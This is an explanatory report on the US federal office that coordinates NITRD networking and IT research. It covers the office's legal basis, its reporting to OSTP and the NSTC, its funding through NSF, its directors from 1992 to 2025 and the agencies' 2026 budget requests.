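# The NITRD National Coordination Office: structure, directors and role in White House science policy

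## What the office is and whom it answers to

The National Coordination Office for Networking and Information Technology Research and Development is a small US federal office in Washington, D.C. It supports the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) Program, the set of federal research programs in computing, networking and software that agencies coordinate and report together under a 1991 law. The agencies run their own projects with their own budgets, which the office does not control. For fiscal year 2026 they requested a total of about $7.8 billion, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the Program's annual report to Congress. The office's staff arrange the meetings at which agencies compare plans, help write joint plans and compile the annual report.

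The office answers to different bodies on different matters. Its director reports to the White House science office, a committee of agencies sets its budget, and its contracts go through the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research. The sections of law that establish the Program do not mention the office.

### From the President down to a working group

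The White House science office is the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Congress created it in 1976 to advise the President on science and technology and to help coordinate research across the government. The President nominates its director, and the Senate confirms the choice. OSTP is small for that job and borrows much of its staff. Its appropriation for fiscal year 2023 was just under $8 million, according to *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, a report by Congress's research service (Blevins, 2023). In February 2020 it had 25 political and career employees and 34 people on detail, who worked there temporarily while remaining employees of their home agencies at the same title and pay.

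An office of that size cannot coordinate federal research by itself, so it works through committees. These committees belong to the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which President Clinton set up by executive order in November 1993. The NSTC is formally a cabinet-level body, chaired by the President, and its members include the Vice President and the heads of the departments that do research. But Blevins notes that it rarely meets with the President or cabinet officials present. The OSTP director usually acts as chair, and OSTP's staff and detailees do the work with people from the agencies. NSTC reports are therefore usually produced by officials well below cabinet rank.

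The reporting chain runs from the President to the NSTC, then to its Committee on Science and Technology Enterprise, and then to the NITRD Subcommittee, where agency representatives manage the Program. The interagency working groups are at the bottom. Each is a standing group of agency experts that covers one research subject, such as AI or wireless spectrum.

The office staffs the Subcommittee and the working groups but is not a link in this chain. The OSTP director appoints the office's director, who reports to OSTP, according to the Congressional Research Service (2016), and the NSTC's charters recognize the office's role. In a newsletter from the office's team at the end of 2024, NITRD (2024) described the whole Program as "reporting directly" to OSTP. That description omits the Subcommittee's parent committee and the council above it, but it is close to accurate because OSTP manages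 the council.

### What the law requires, and of whom

The Program's legal basis is the High-Performance Computing Act of December 1991. Several agencies already had computing programs, and Congress wrote in the Act's opening findings, now part of the U.S. Code, that better long-term coordination and planning among the agencies would make those programs more effective.

Congress has reauthorized and expanded the Program three times, in 1998, 2007 and 2017. The *American Innovation and Competitiveness Act* of January 2017 renamed what had been the National High-Performance Computing Program and replaced "high-performance computing" with "networking and information technology" nearly throughout the text. It repealed two sections about building research networks, which the growth of the internet had made obsolete. It also required the heads of the participating agencies to review the Program's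 structure periodically and write strategic plans for it. A smaller amendment in August 2022 added a duty to improve the security of the systems on which universities keep sensitive, federally funded research data.

The current law, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code from section 5511 onward, requires the President to implement the Program. "The Director" must set its goals and priorities, define the subject categories under which agencies report their spending (the program component areas), provide for coordination among agencies, and send Congress an annual report with the President's budget. The Director must also "encourage and monitor" the agencies' efforts to put enough money and management attention into the strategic plans. Each agency must tell the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the President's budget, what part of its request belongs to the Program. OMB must review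 these reports and state the sums in the budget. An outside advisory committee must evaluate the Program and report to Congress at least once every three fiscal years.

In the Act, "the Director" means the director of OSTP, not the head of the coordination office. Sections 5511 and 5512, which establish the Program and describe the research it should encourage, do not provide for a coordination office or for its director, staff or funding. The Code editors' notes to section 5511 mention the office, but only because they reprint a 1997 executive order. In that order, President Clinton told the office's director to give technical assistance to a presidential advisory committee on information technology, which was due to end in June 2005.

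In section 9412 of the same title of the U.S. Code, Congress ordered the OSTP director to establish or designate a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office, appoint its director and ensure that it has sufficient staff. The NITRD office has no such clause. Instead, OSTP has used the office since 1992 to carry out its director's general duty to "provide for interagency coordination". As far as the 1991 Act goes, OSTP could therefore reorganize or close the office without Congress's consent. Someone would still have to produce the annual report and help the agencies with their plans, and that need probably protects the office more than a charter would.

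### The Subcommittee and its members

The office most directly serves the NITRD Subcommittee. As of June 2026, the subcommittee had 23 member agencies, plus representatives of OSTP and OMB, according to NITRD's *Organization* page. It meets in person three times a year and online as needed. Each member agency names a primary representative and an alternate.

The office's director co-chairs the committee with a member-agency representative whom OSTP designates. According to a history of the office compiled by NITRD (2012), the director chaired the predecessor committee alone for most of the 1990s, and an NSF official chaired it alone from October 1999. The joint arrangement began in fiscal year 2002, and for at least the next ten years the agency co-chair was the head of NSF's computing directorate or someone acting in that post. The director has unusual standing for the head of a support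 office, since he or she runs the staff and also co-chairs the committee that the staff supports.

Most of the other members are research managers. The roster that NITRD published in April 2024 included the director of the information technology laboratory at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the head of an office at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and NASA's chief science data officer, along with several program managers. OMB sent two program examiners, who review agencies' budget requests. The members know what their agencies are doing in computing and can often redirect some of it, but few could make commitments for a whole department.

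Member agencies have a seat on the Subcommittee, while other agencies take part in working groups and other activities without one. In 2022 there were 26 members and more than 80 participating agencies, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2023 Budget* (2022). The table below groups the 2024 roster by department and lists it alongside the participating bodies in the 2026 supplement, which does not separate members from other participants. The table omits OSTP and OMB.

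| Department or agency | Seats on the Subcommittee, April 2024 | Participating bodies, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense (the Department of War in the 2026 list) | 6 | 10 |
| Health and Human Services | 4 | 6 |
| Commerce | 3 | 6 |
| Energy | 3 | 4 |
| Interior | 1 | 3 |
| Justice | 1 | 2 |
| Homeland Security, State, Veterans Affairs | 1 each | 1 each |
| Agriculture, Transportation | none | 3 each |
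| Treasury | none | 2 |
| Education | none | 1 |
| Other agencies | 3 (NASA, NSF, National Reconnaissance Office) | 4 (NASA, NSF, National Archives, the intelligence research agency IARPA) |
| Total | 24 | 47 |

Defense is the largest group in both columns because the armed services, DARPA and the National Security Agency each take part separately. The departments without a seat in 2024 mostly use computing research for other purposes, such as farming or road safety.

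### A change of parent committee

The Subcommittee has moved around within the White House committee system, and official descriptions from different years differ on where it belongs. When the office opened in 1992, before the NSTC existed, the computing subcommittee was under a forerunner of the council. It then passed through two short-lived NSTC committees on information and communications. From fiscal year 1998 it was under the Committee on Technology, except for one year under a "Senior Principals Group". It took its present form as the NITRD Subcommittee on February 14, 2005. NITRD's 2009 page *About the Subcommittee on Networking and Information Technology Research and Development* still placed it under the Committee on Technology, as did the office's own history in February 2012.

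By the end of the first Trump administration, the NITRD Subcommittee had moved to the Committee on Science and Technology Enterprise, where an archived White House page from that time lists it. According to the page, the administration formed this committee in response to the research priorities memo for the fiscal year 2019 budget, which OMB and OSTP issued in August 2017. The move therefore took place between August 2017 and January 2021. No more precise date seems to be on record.

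Nor is there any sign that the Subcommittee moved back under President Biden. Blevins placed it under Science and Technology Enterprise in February 2023, NITRD did the same in May 2024, and the committee is still its parent on the June 2026 page. (Blevins also writes that this committee "formed" the Subcommittee, which cannot be literally true, since the Subcommittee is about twelve years older.)

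The Committee on Technology dealt with particular technologies, such as advanced manufacturing, nanotechnology and AI, while the Committee on Science and Technology Enterprise took on matters that affect all federal research, such as laboratory infrastructure and the transfer of inventions to industry. As a result, the NSTC's subcommittee on machine learning and AI stayed with the Committee on Technology when NITRD left, although NITRD has its own AI working group. The move seems to have changed little for the office itself. Its director co-chaired the NITRD Subcommittee with an agency representative before the move and still does.

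### Housing at NSF, staff and money

NSF does not direct the office's work, though the office can look like part of NSF because its official notices come out under NSF's name. In March 2025 the office's mailing address was NSF's headquarters in Alexandria, Virginia, but its staff worked at 490 L'Enfant Plaza SW in Washington, according to NITRD's page on the office. Hosting the office is not among the duties that the U.S. Code gives NSF under the Program, which are to provide computing infrastructure for science, support basic research and improve teaching.

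NSF mainly provides a way to hire and pay people. GAO, Congress's auditor, gave the clearest account of this in its December 2022 report, *Federal Research and Development*. It found that, as of August 2022, the office had one employee on detail from a participating agency and 17 contractor staff, and that its funding and service contracts ran through NSF. GAO also looked at three similar coordination offices, and the comparison suggests that relying on a host agency in this way is normal.

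| Program the office supports | Agency contributions, fiscal year 2020 | Staff on detail, 2022 | Contractor staff, 2022 | Contracts through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NITRD | $4.4 million | 1 | 17 | NSF |
| Nanotechnology | $2.9 million | 2 | 12 | NSF |
| Global change research | $8.1 million | 3 | 25 | NASA |
| Quantum information science | no official budget | 5 | none | not applicable |

The participating agencies fund the office. Congress appropriates nothing to the NSTC directly, so the agencies share the running costs of joint activities, and OSTP's yearly account of who paid what is informally called the "Pass the Hat" report. Officials call the NITRD office's arrangement a distributed cost budget. The Subcommittee sets the office's budget, and each agency is then assessed a share that depends in part on how much computing research it has recently reported to the Program. Some agencies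 with small budgets pay nothing.

The Defense Department paid $1.3 million and NSF $1.2 million of the office's $4.4 million budget for fiscal year 2020. These contributions only roughly matched the two agencies' shares of research spending. By GAO's figures, they accounted for about 49 percent of the Program's spending that year and about 57 percent of the office's budget. The office's budget came to about six cents for every $100 of the $7.2 billion that the agencies reported for the research itself. No later figure for the office appears to be public, in NSF's budget requests or elsewhere, so its present size is uncertain.

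The agencies whose work the office coordinates decide, through the Subcommittee, how much coordination they will pay for, so the office is unlikely to act as their critic. GAO's interviews support this. The directors of the coordination offices said their role was largely coordination. They do not tell agencies what their research priorities should be or direct any agency's funding. OSTP officials added that the offices give agencies no feedback on duplication or on whether they are keeping to strategic priorities. The 1991 Act makes the OSTP director responsible for that kind of monitoring, and OSTP has not delegated it to the coordination offices.

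### Names and functions

The office has had four names, which follow the changing official vocabulary for computing research:

- National Coordination Office for High Performance Computing and Communications, from September 1992
- National Coordination Office for Computing, Information, and Communications, from about fiscal year 1997
- National Coordination Office for Information Technology Research and Development, from October 2000
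- National Coordination Office for Networking and Information Technology Research and Development, from July 1, 2005

The office was using its present name more than eleven years before Congress wrote that name into the statute. Older documents that use any of its earlier names refer to the same office.

Its functions have to do with documents and meetings for the most part. On its own page, NITRD describes day-to-day support for the Subcommittee and the working groups, including technical expertise, planning, meeting space and administrative help, and then gives the following main activities:

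- preparing the annual supplement to the President's budget
- preparing strategic plans, workshop reports and guides to federal computing resources
- running the Program's website
- supporting outside reviews of the Program by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of experts from outside government, and sending the results to Congress
- holding public meetings and giving expert presentations

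After an outside review, the office is to "undertake to effect positive changes in the Program", which sounds more like management than support. It has no authority over any agency's budget or staff, so it would have to persuade the Subcommittee, which its director co-chairs, to make the changes.

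## The directors from 1992 to 2026

Sixteen people led the office between September 1992 and June 2025, four of them as acting directors. The names and dates in the table come from NITRD's published list of directors. That list omits home agencies, so the last column is based on biographies and appointment announcements.

| No. | Director | Term | Home agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Donald A.B. Lindberg | September 1992 – March 1995 | National Library of Medicine |
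| 2 | John C. Toole | March 1995 – July 1997 | unconfirmed |
| 3 | Sally E. Howe (acting) | July 1997 – December 1997 | the office's own staff, earlier NIST |
| 4 | Kay Howell | December 1997 – September 2000 | Defense Department |
| 5 | Cita M. Furlani | October 2000 – November 2002 | NIST |
| 6 | David B. Nelson | December 2002 – April 2005 | unconfirmed |
| 7 | Simon Szykman | May 2005 – January 2007 | unconfirmed |
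| 8 | Charles Romine (acting) | January 2007 – October 2007 | unconfirmed |
| 9 | Christopher L. Greer | October 2007 – September 2009 | unconfirmed |
| 10 | Ernest L. McDuffie (acting) | September 2009 – November 2009 | unconfirmed |
| 11 | George O. Strawn | November 2009 – June 2015 | NSF |
| 12 | Keith Marzullo | June 2015 – July 2016 | NSF |
| 13 | Bryan Biegel | August 2016 – August 2018 | NASA |
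| 14 | Kamie Roberts | August 2018 – October 2023 | NIST |
| 15 | Craig Schlenoff | October 2023 – December 2024 | NIST |
| 16 | Kirk Dohne (acting) | December 2024 – June 2025 | NIST |

The official numbering counts acting directors. When NITRD announced Schlenoff's appointment in October 2023, it called him the 15th director, but he was only the 12th to hold the post in full. Dohne's number in the table continues the same count. The announcement also gave July 2018 as the end of Biegel's term, a month earlier than the directors list does. A larger discrepancy is in Dohne's title. His NITRD biography, *Kirk Dohne*, has the heading "Director", but the directors list gives his title as acting director, and he signed the January 2025 newsletter with that title (NITRD, 2025).

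### Length of service

Directors have typically stayed about two years. Ten of the twelve full directors served between 13 and 33 months. Strawn served five years and seven months and Roberts five years and two months, so together they led the office for about a third of the period. The acting directors served two to nine months each, and none later became full director.

The presidency has changed hands six times since the office opened, and each time the sitting director stayed for more than four months under the new administration. Roberts served more than two years under President Trump and then more than two under President Biden. Changes of president therefore do not explain the turnover. The directorship looks like a career post, even though a White House official chooses the director.

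The White House was more visibly involved in the early appointments. According to NITRD's *John C. Toole*, OSTP director John Gibbons and Anita Jones, the Defense Department's director of research and engineering, jointly appointed Toole. Jones chaired the NSTC committee above the computing subcommittee. In November 1997 the White House announced in a press release that Gibbons intended to appoint Kay Howell, then a director at the Defense Department. Farber (1997) forwarded the release to a mailing list in *WH Press release/Kay Howell to head NCO*. The office itself announced the later appointments of Biegel in 2016 and Schlenoff in 2023.

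Long-serving staff can make up for some of the turnover among directors. Sally Howe joined the office in 1992, its first year, and stayed until 2007, according to NITRD's *Sally E. Howe*. She worked under six full directors, edited the annual budget supplements, ran the office for five months and spent her last six years as associate director.

### Where the directors came from

NITRD's *Donald A.B. Lindberg* reports that Lindberg, the first director, also headed the National Library of Medicine, the government's medical library, throughout his time at the office. He therefore came to the Program's meetings as the head of a large institution.

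The directors since 2009 have come from less senior posts. Strawn had been NSF's chief information officer, and Marzullo had run its division for computer and network systems, according to MeriTalk's *Keith Marzullo*. Biegel had been deputy chief of NASA's supercomputing division. At NIST, Roberts had been chief of staff of the information technology laboratory, Schlenoff had led a robotics research group, and Dohne had been associate director of the engineering laboratory. They were close in rank to the research managers who sit on the Subcommittee.

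Most of them also knew the Program from the agencies' side:

- Strawn had co-chaired the Subcommittee's predecessor for NSF in fiscal year 2002, eight years before he returned to the table as the office's director.
- Marzullo had co-chaired senior steering groups on cybersecurity and on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls machinery.
- Biegel had represented NASA on the Subcommittee and co-chaired the working group on high-end computing, according to Wright (2016), in *Announcement of New NITRD NCO Director*.
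- Roberts had represented NIST on the Subcommittee and spent ten months as the office's deputy director.
- Schlenoff had co-chaired the AI working group.

An earlier example is David Nelson, director from 2002, who had chaired the computing subcommittee for the Energy Department in fiscal year 1991, before the office existed, according to the history that NITRD compiled. Dohne is the exception among recent directors, since his official biography lists no earlier role in the Program.

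At least four of the sixteen directors came from NIST. NITRD's *Cita M. Furlani* lists chief information officer and laboratory director among Furlani's posts there. The other three served one after another, so a NIST employee headed the office from August 2018 to June 2025.

### What a detail means for a director

Roberts served "on detail" from NIST, according to NITRD's *Kamie Roberts*, and Strawn was "on assignment" from NSF, according to NITRD's *George O. Strawn*. Employees on detail keep their posts at the home agency and return when the detail ends. The host office gets an experienced manager without creating a permanent post, while the home agency does without that person until then.

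This is a convenient way for a small office with no budget line of its own to find a director. It also means that the director may be the office's only federal employee. Roberts was director in August 2022, so she was almost certainly the one employee on detail whom GAO counted then.

The arrangement gives a director several loyalties. Roberts was a NIST employee and a member of OSTP's staff, and her office depended on NSF for its contracts and on the Subcommittee, where NIST had a seat, for its budget. There is no sign that any director favored their home agency, and the office has no research money to direct. The arrangement is more likely to make directors cautious, because someone who expects to return to an agency within a year or two has little reason to pick fights with it, or with the other agencies whose managers will soon be colleagues again.

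In November 2024, two former directors, Roberts and Biegel, were serving under Schlenoff on the Subcommittee they had each co-chaired. The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) lists Roberts as NIST's second representative and Biegel as NASA's. However, having a job to return to also gives a director on detail some protection from the White House, because a director whom OSTP replaced would lose only the assignment.

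Details are temporary, but this does not fully explain the short terms, since Strawn and Roberts each stayed for more than five years. The 1991 Act does not mention the post, so it sets no term for it. How long a director serves presumably depends on what OSTP wants, how long the home agency can spare the person, and the director's own plans. The reasons particular terms ended are not public.

### The turnover of 2024 and 2025

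Schlenoff had been deputy director for about a month when he succeeded Roberts in October 2023. In June 2024 he began looking for a deputy. Applications were due June 24, and the new deputy would support the Program and oversee the office's operations (NITRD, 2024).

The search took about four months. On October 30 NITRD announced that Dohne had become deputy director, effective October 22. Soon afterward, Schlenoff announced at a Subcommittee meeting that he was leaving. In NITRD's December newsletter he wrote that he would return to NIST and that Dohne had stepped in as acting director. He gave no reason for leaving. He put his time in the role at "15+ months", which seems to include his first weeks as deputy. Dohne had been at the office for at most ten weeks when he became acting director.

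Dohne may have had no deputy, since NITRD listed only him under the office's leadership in March 2025. During his six months as director, the office published two requests for public comment on federal AI plans, in February and April. His term ended in June 2025, according to the directors list.

### Who has led the office since June 2025

No successor to Dohne is on public record. NITRD's general page about the Program, updated on May 8, 2026, describes the office's work and links to the list of past directors but does not name a current one. The news items on NITRD's home page ran to April 2026 and included no announcement of a new director.

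Someone may well be running the office, with or without the title of director. NITRD's website does not reliably record appointments. Its news items also omit Dohne's promotion to acting director, which the newsletter reported in December 2024. Every entry in the directors list has an end date, so the list may cover only people who have left. The Program has also continued to publish, releasing its annual budget supplement in May 2026.

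That supplement is less helpful than its predecessors. The National Science and Technology Council's fiscal year 2025 edition, published in November 2024, lists in its front matter the Subcommittee's co-chairs (Joydip Kundu of NSF and Schlenoff), its executive secretary (Nekeia Butler, of the office's staff), the office's director and the representatives of each member agency. The fiscal year 2026 edition names only the Council's chair, OSTP director Michael Kratsios, and its executive director, Lisa Friedersdorf. Its front matter lists the agencies participating in the Subcommittee but does not mention the coordination office, and its list of abbreviations has no entry for "NCO".

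The names are probably missing because the format changed, not because the posts were empty. The Council left out the agencies' representatives as well as the co-chairs and the director, and all of those seats are unlikely to have been vacant at once. The supplement used to be a yearly public record of who ran the Subcommittee and the office, but the 2026 edition does not include this information.

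### The agency co-chair

It is also unclear who the Subcommittee's agency co-chair is. Until at least 2012, the head of NSF's computing directorate, which funds academic computing research, held the seat. Ruzena Bajcsy was first and served as sole chair. Strawn, Peter Freeman, Deborah Crawford, Jeannette Wing, Peter Arzberger and Farnam Jahanian followed as co-chairs, with Crawford serving twice.

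Greg Hager took the seat on June 3, 2024, when he became head of the directorate. The July newsletter from NITRD (2024) reported that he had delegated the role to Kundu, the directorate's deputy head, effective July 22. The seat had usually gone to someone more senior, but Kundu had already worked with the Subcommittee in several roles over many years. According to NSF, Kundu had also been a program examiner at OMB, and so had seen research budgets from the White House's side.

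Kundu and Dohne, who were on NITRD's list in March 2025, are the last co-chairs it is known to have named. Within months both had left the jobs that gave them those seats. In *Farewell Message*, Hager (2025) announced a return to Johns Hopkins University effective May 9, with Ellen Zegura as acting head of NSF's computing directorate. Dohne's term ended in June. That summer NSF appointed Irina Dolinskaya deputy head of the computing directorate, the job Kundu had held, and Kundu went to the geosciences directorate. By May 2026 Dolinskaya was head of the computing directorate and Kundu was head of geosciences, according to Zhang (2026) in *NSF Elevates Career Staff to Lead Directorates*.

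No public document appears to name the present co-chair. If OSTP has returned to the older practice of having the head of NSF's computing directorate serve, the co-chair is most likely Dolinskaya, who signed the directorate's spring 2026 newsletter as its head. But Kundu could also have kept the role, since the co-chair must come from a member agency and Kundu still works for one. If the directorate's head does hold the role again, it has probably become more stable. Hager led the directorate for only eleven months before returning to a university, and in October 2024 six of NSF's eight assistant directors were scientists on temporary appointments. NSF has since put career staff, including Dolinskaya, in charge of its directorates.

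## How the office coordinates agencies: working groups and the 2026 budget report

The Subcommittee meets in person only three times a year, so the agencies do most of their comparing and planning in its working groups. The office compiles the annual budget supplement, which shows what the agencies plan to spend.

### Inside a working group

The program managers and technical experts in a working group, including its co-chairs, keep their regular jobs at the agencies. According to NITRD, the AI group's co-chairs in March 2025 were Steven Lee of the Energy Department, Nikunj Oza of NASA, and Michael Littman, who ran NSF's division for information and intelligent systems. An agency does not need a large budget to co-chair a group. For 2026, NASA requested $4 million in the AI category, compared with $412 million for NSF and about $396 million for the Energy Department.

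The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), the outside panel that reviews the Program, described the purpose of such working groups in *Ensuring Leadership in Federally Funded Research and Development in Information Technology* (2015). Members tell one another about current and planned programs, share experts for reviewing proposals and discuss advances in the field. They also look for work at other agencies that they can build on instead of duplicating, and some groups plan joint programs.

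The office's staff host meetings and prepare documents for the NITRD groups, and they also support other bodies. According to the National Science and Technology Council, Faisal D'Souza of the office was executive secretary of its separate subcommittee on machine learning and AI in November 2024.

The working groups produce strategic plans, workshop reports and inventories, none of which commits an agency to spend money. The strategic plans are the most substantial of these and set out the agencies' shared research priorities. In December 2024 the Program was preparing a privacy research strategy and a plan for digital health research, according to NITRD. The groups' more modest products include podcast episodes in which Lee and Littman discussed AI with colleagues from other agencies.

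### Standing groups and temporary committees

In March 2025, NITRD listed ten standing working groups, covering AI, big data, cybersecurity, digital health, high-end computing, large-scale networking, networked physical systems, privacy, robotics and wireless spectrum. There were also three communities of practice, which are looser forums for specialists. One, the Joint Engineering Team, holds public meetings where people who run research networks compare plans and problems.

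The other two bodies on the list were fast-track action committees, temporary groups with a specific task. One was assigned to write a research plan for digital twins, which are computer models of a particular physical object or system. The other dealt with the resilience of cyber-physical systems. Kirk Dohne, then the office's acting director, co-chaired both committees but none of the standing groups, so the head of the office seems to take a more direct part in these temporary groups.

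It is not clear which of these groups are active now. The 2025 budget supplement had a section on the working groups' priorities and joint activities. The 2026 edition describes research subjects and lists the agencies that fund them, but leaves out the groups. The groups may well still be meeting, since the report's format changed in other ways too.

### How the agencies' figures reach Congress

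The Program has no budget of its own. Its published total is the sum of what the agencies classify as computing research within their own budgets, as PCAST explained in *Designing a Digital Future* (2013). Each agency sorts this spending into program component areas, of which there are now 12. Some agencies count the entire budget of a unit, as NSF did with its computing directorate at the time of the 2013 review. Others, such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH), asked their offices every year which spending belonged in which category. The office compiles the results, and the supplement goes to Congress as a product of the NSTC.

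The May 2026 supplement is also the annual report that the National AI Initiative Act requires. That report should cover progress on the National AI Research Institutes, which are research centers led by NSF. The 2025 edition had a budget section and an appendix on the institutes. In the 2026 edition, the National Science and Technology Council calls the institutes an important investment and refers readers to an NSF web page.

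The 1991 law calls for the supplement to accompany the President's budget. The President sent the 2026 budget to Congress on May 2, 2025, but the supplement came out a year later, in May 2026. By then the fiscal year was more than half over, Congress had already set the 2026 budgets of NSF and NIST, and the administration had submitted its request for 2027. The supplement was therefore too late to help Congress decide on the budget it describes. The 2025 edition was also late, appearing in the second month of its fiscal year.

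### What the agencies requested for 2026

The agencies requested $7.83 billion for 2026, a third less than the $11.63 billion they estimated for 2025. NSF and NIH account for more than 60 percent of the difference.

| Agency | 2025 estimate ($ million) | 2026 request ($ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 2,970.6 | 1,754.9 | −41% |
| Defense, except DARPA | 2,130.6 | 1,579.0 | −26% |
| NSF | 1,961.9 | 836.4 | −57% |
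| Energy | 1,791.4 | 1,497.6 | −16% |
| DARPA | 1,363.0 | 1,469.6 | +8% |
| National Telecommunications and Information Administration | 416.4 | 26.1 | −94% |
| All others | 997.2 | 668.5 | −33% |
| Total | 11,631.1 | 7,832.1 | −33% |

A one-year jump in the telecommunications agency's spending somewhat exaggerates the fall. Its spending rose from $27 million in 2024 to $416 million in 2025, almost all of it for wireless research, and then returned to its earlier level. Without that agency, the total would have fallen by 30 percent. Four small contributors, including the Environmental Protection Agency, dropped to zero.

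The same money looks different by subject:

| Program component area | 2025 estimate ($ million) | 2026 request ($ million) | Change | Largest contributor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 | −22% | NSF |
| High-capability computing infrastructure and applications | 1,894.1 | 1,429.8 | −25% | Energy |
| Large-scale data management and analysis | 1,866.4 | 1,073.4 | −42% | NIH |
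| Electronics for networking and IT | 905.5 | 1,071.3 | +18% | DARPA |
| Communication networks and systems | 1,224.0 | 572.2 | −53% | Defense, except DARPA |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 833.8 | 502.9 | −40% | DARPA |
| Human interaction, communication and augmentation | 715.4 | 367.0 | −49% | NIH |
| Research for high-capability computing systems | 488.3 | 282.0 | −42% | Energy |
| Robotics and autonomous systems | 427.9 | 278.7 | −35% | Defense, except DARPA |
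| Software productivity, sustainability and quality | 338.1 | 178.3 | −47% | NIH |
| Education and workforce | 327.9 | 151.0 | −54% | NIH |
| Networked physical systems | 252.2 | 91.5 | −64% | NSF |

Electronics was the only category that grew, because DARPA raised its request there by $270 million while every other agency that works on electronics asked for less.

The National Science and Technology Council gives two main reasons for the reductions. The first is that actual spending in high-priority fields tends to exceed requests, because agencies receive and fund more proposals than they planned for. The second is that agencies are looking for savings. The first reason can hardly explain a 57 percent fall at NSF, though it might explain a modest gap in any year. The agencies' own figures suggest that the reductions come from cuts to whole agency budgets. NIH's request fell by between 35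 and 51 percent in all 12 categories, which looks more like a general cut than a series of decisions about computing. NSF was more selective, proposing to cut the AI category by 25 percent and each of the other 11 by at least 55 percent.

### Two totals for AI

The supplement gives $2.8 billion as the request for AI research, but its AI category contains only $1,834.0 million. The larger figure also includes $988.8 million for AI work, such as analyzing medical data, that agencies reported under other categories, for a total of $2,822.8 million. Those categories already include the $988.8 million, so adding it to the Program's $7.83 billion would count it twice.

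NIH reported $576.3 million of the extra amount, more than half of it under large-scale data management. The AI total therefore depends a good deal on how NIH classifies its projects.

The Council writes of the "prioritization" of AI in the 2026 request, but that priority is visible only in the narrower AI category, which fell by less than the Program as a whole. On the broader count, AI research fell by 33 percent, from $4,191.3 million to $2,822.8 million. The Program fell by the same percentage, so AI's share of the total was 36 percent in both years.

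### What Congress appropriated

These 2026 figures are all requests, and Congress did not accept the administration's plan for NSF. It gave NSF $8,750.0 million for 2026, only 3 percent less than the year before, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a background paper for a hearing in July. If computing research kept its 2025 share of NSF's budget, it would receive about $1.9 billion, more than twice the request, but NSF can change that share. NIST's budget rose from $1,156.9 million to $1,847.1 million, but much of the increase was for one-time projects that Congress chose.

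These are budgets for whole agencies. There seems to be no published total of what Congress provided for the Program in 2026, because the agencies first have to sort their appropriations into the 12 categories. The 2027 supplement would normally estimate that total, but it is unclear whether it has come out. The committee's paper puts NSF's part of the 2027 request at $821.3 million, slightly less than the request for 2026, so the administration has again asked for a deep cut.

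### How reliable the totals are

PCAST had questioned the Program's totals well before these cuts. In December 2010 it concluded that the country was investing far less in computing research than the $4 billion or more in the federal budget figures, because a substantial part of the money supported research in other fields. According to the Computing Research Association's *White House Offers Strong Show of Support for PCAST IT R&D Findings* (2010), NIH, for example, had reported over $1 billion for fiscal year 2009, but a review found that only 2 to 11 percent of it was IT research. The rest was mostly computing infrastructure for other kinds of research.

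The panel recommended that the office and OMB separate such infrastructure from computing research in the reporting categories. It also wanted the office to create a public database of the research. Neither had happened by the 2013 review. PCAST found that agencies organized their budgets differently and answered to different committees of Congress, which gave them little reason to adopt a common format. Where classification required judgment, an agency's results could vary from year to year.

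Agencies also had a financial reason to interpret the categories narrowly, since reporting more computing research could increase their share of the office's costs, while the office had a reason to define them broadly to bring in more money. The incentive was probably weak for large agencies. In 2020, the office cost about six cents per $100 of reported research, so at that average rate another $100 million of research would have added roughly $60,000 to an agency's share. The fee may have mattered more to agencies deciding whether to join. Some agency staff told PCAST that it was a deterrent where computing was not central to the agency's mission.

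The categories were also out of date. Seven of the eight in use in 2015 dated from 2001, and none showed how much the government spent on robotics. The office had earlier argued for keeping the categories unchanged so that people could compare spending over many years. When PCAST asked again in 2015, participants in the Program said that OMB wanted no changes, but budget staff at OMB and OSTP told the panel that they strongly supported regular updates.

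This time the Program replaced the eight categories with ten, beginning with the 2017 budget, according to NITRD. It now has 12. Four of the categories that PCAST proposed in 2015 remain in use under the same or nearly the same names, including large-scale data management and networked physical systems. Robotics and AI now have categories of their own.

The supplement still combines infrastructure and research in every subject except high-capability computing, which already had separate categories for them in 2013. NIH is still the largest contributor to the total. If only 11 percent of its 2026 request were computing research in the strict sense, the highest share in the old review, more than $1.5 billion of the Program's $7.83 billion would belong to other fields. NIH's research has changed since that review, so the true figure could be much smaller. The supplement is more useful for following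 one agency over time than for measuring how much the government spends on computing research.

### Coordination without authority

The reviews were more favorable about the coordination itself. The 2010 report found the Program well coordinated, according to its summary on The IT Law Wiki. In 2013 PCAST called the Program an effective way to share information and coordinate activities that benefit several agencies. In 2015 it judged the model appropriate and wrote that the office "ably executes its duties".

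But the 2015 review also called it a significant concern that the Program's leaders, while managing the exchange of information well, did not lead change toward an agreed strategy. Engagement varied widely from group to group, and there was little understanding of how the Program created, evaluated or closed them. The panel recommended written rules for starting and ending groups, and regular reviews of each one. Gregory Hager, who briefly co-chaired the Subcommittee in 2024, had co-chaired the panel's working group on this review.

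The panel had also found that groups worked best when their members were senior enough to act on what they agreed. It favored senior steering groups, whose members usually had some control over budgets. NITRD had one such group in 2008 and five by 2012. NITRD's March 2025 list has none, and the former steering groups on big data and wireless spectrum appear as ordinary working groups. Some senior people, including Littman, still took part, but the Program seems to have given up the format the panel most wanted it to expand.

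The Program's achievements between 2010 and 2013 depended partly on White House interest. PCAST found notable progress on big data, cybersecurity, health IT and systems that connect computers with the physical world. All four fields had steering groups, several of which had formed in response to presidential initiatives. PCAST had also recommended a joint plan for long-term research into new kinds of supercomputers, but there was little progress on it. Coordination may have helped in the successful fields, but its effect is hard to separate from that of presidential attention.

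According to the Congressional Research Service's *The President's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (February 2014), some experts think the NSTC as a whole also has too little authority over the agencies. In May 2023 GAO urged OSTP to make better use of the NSTC's committees and to track progress across agencies. Blevins and Roan (2023), in *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, write that Congress could strengthen the system by funding the NSTC directly or by putting its structure into law. They also warn that a fixed structure might make it harder for the NSTC to adapt as science changes.

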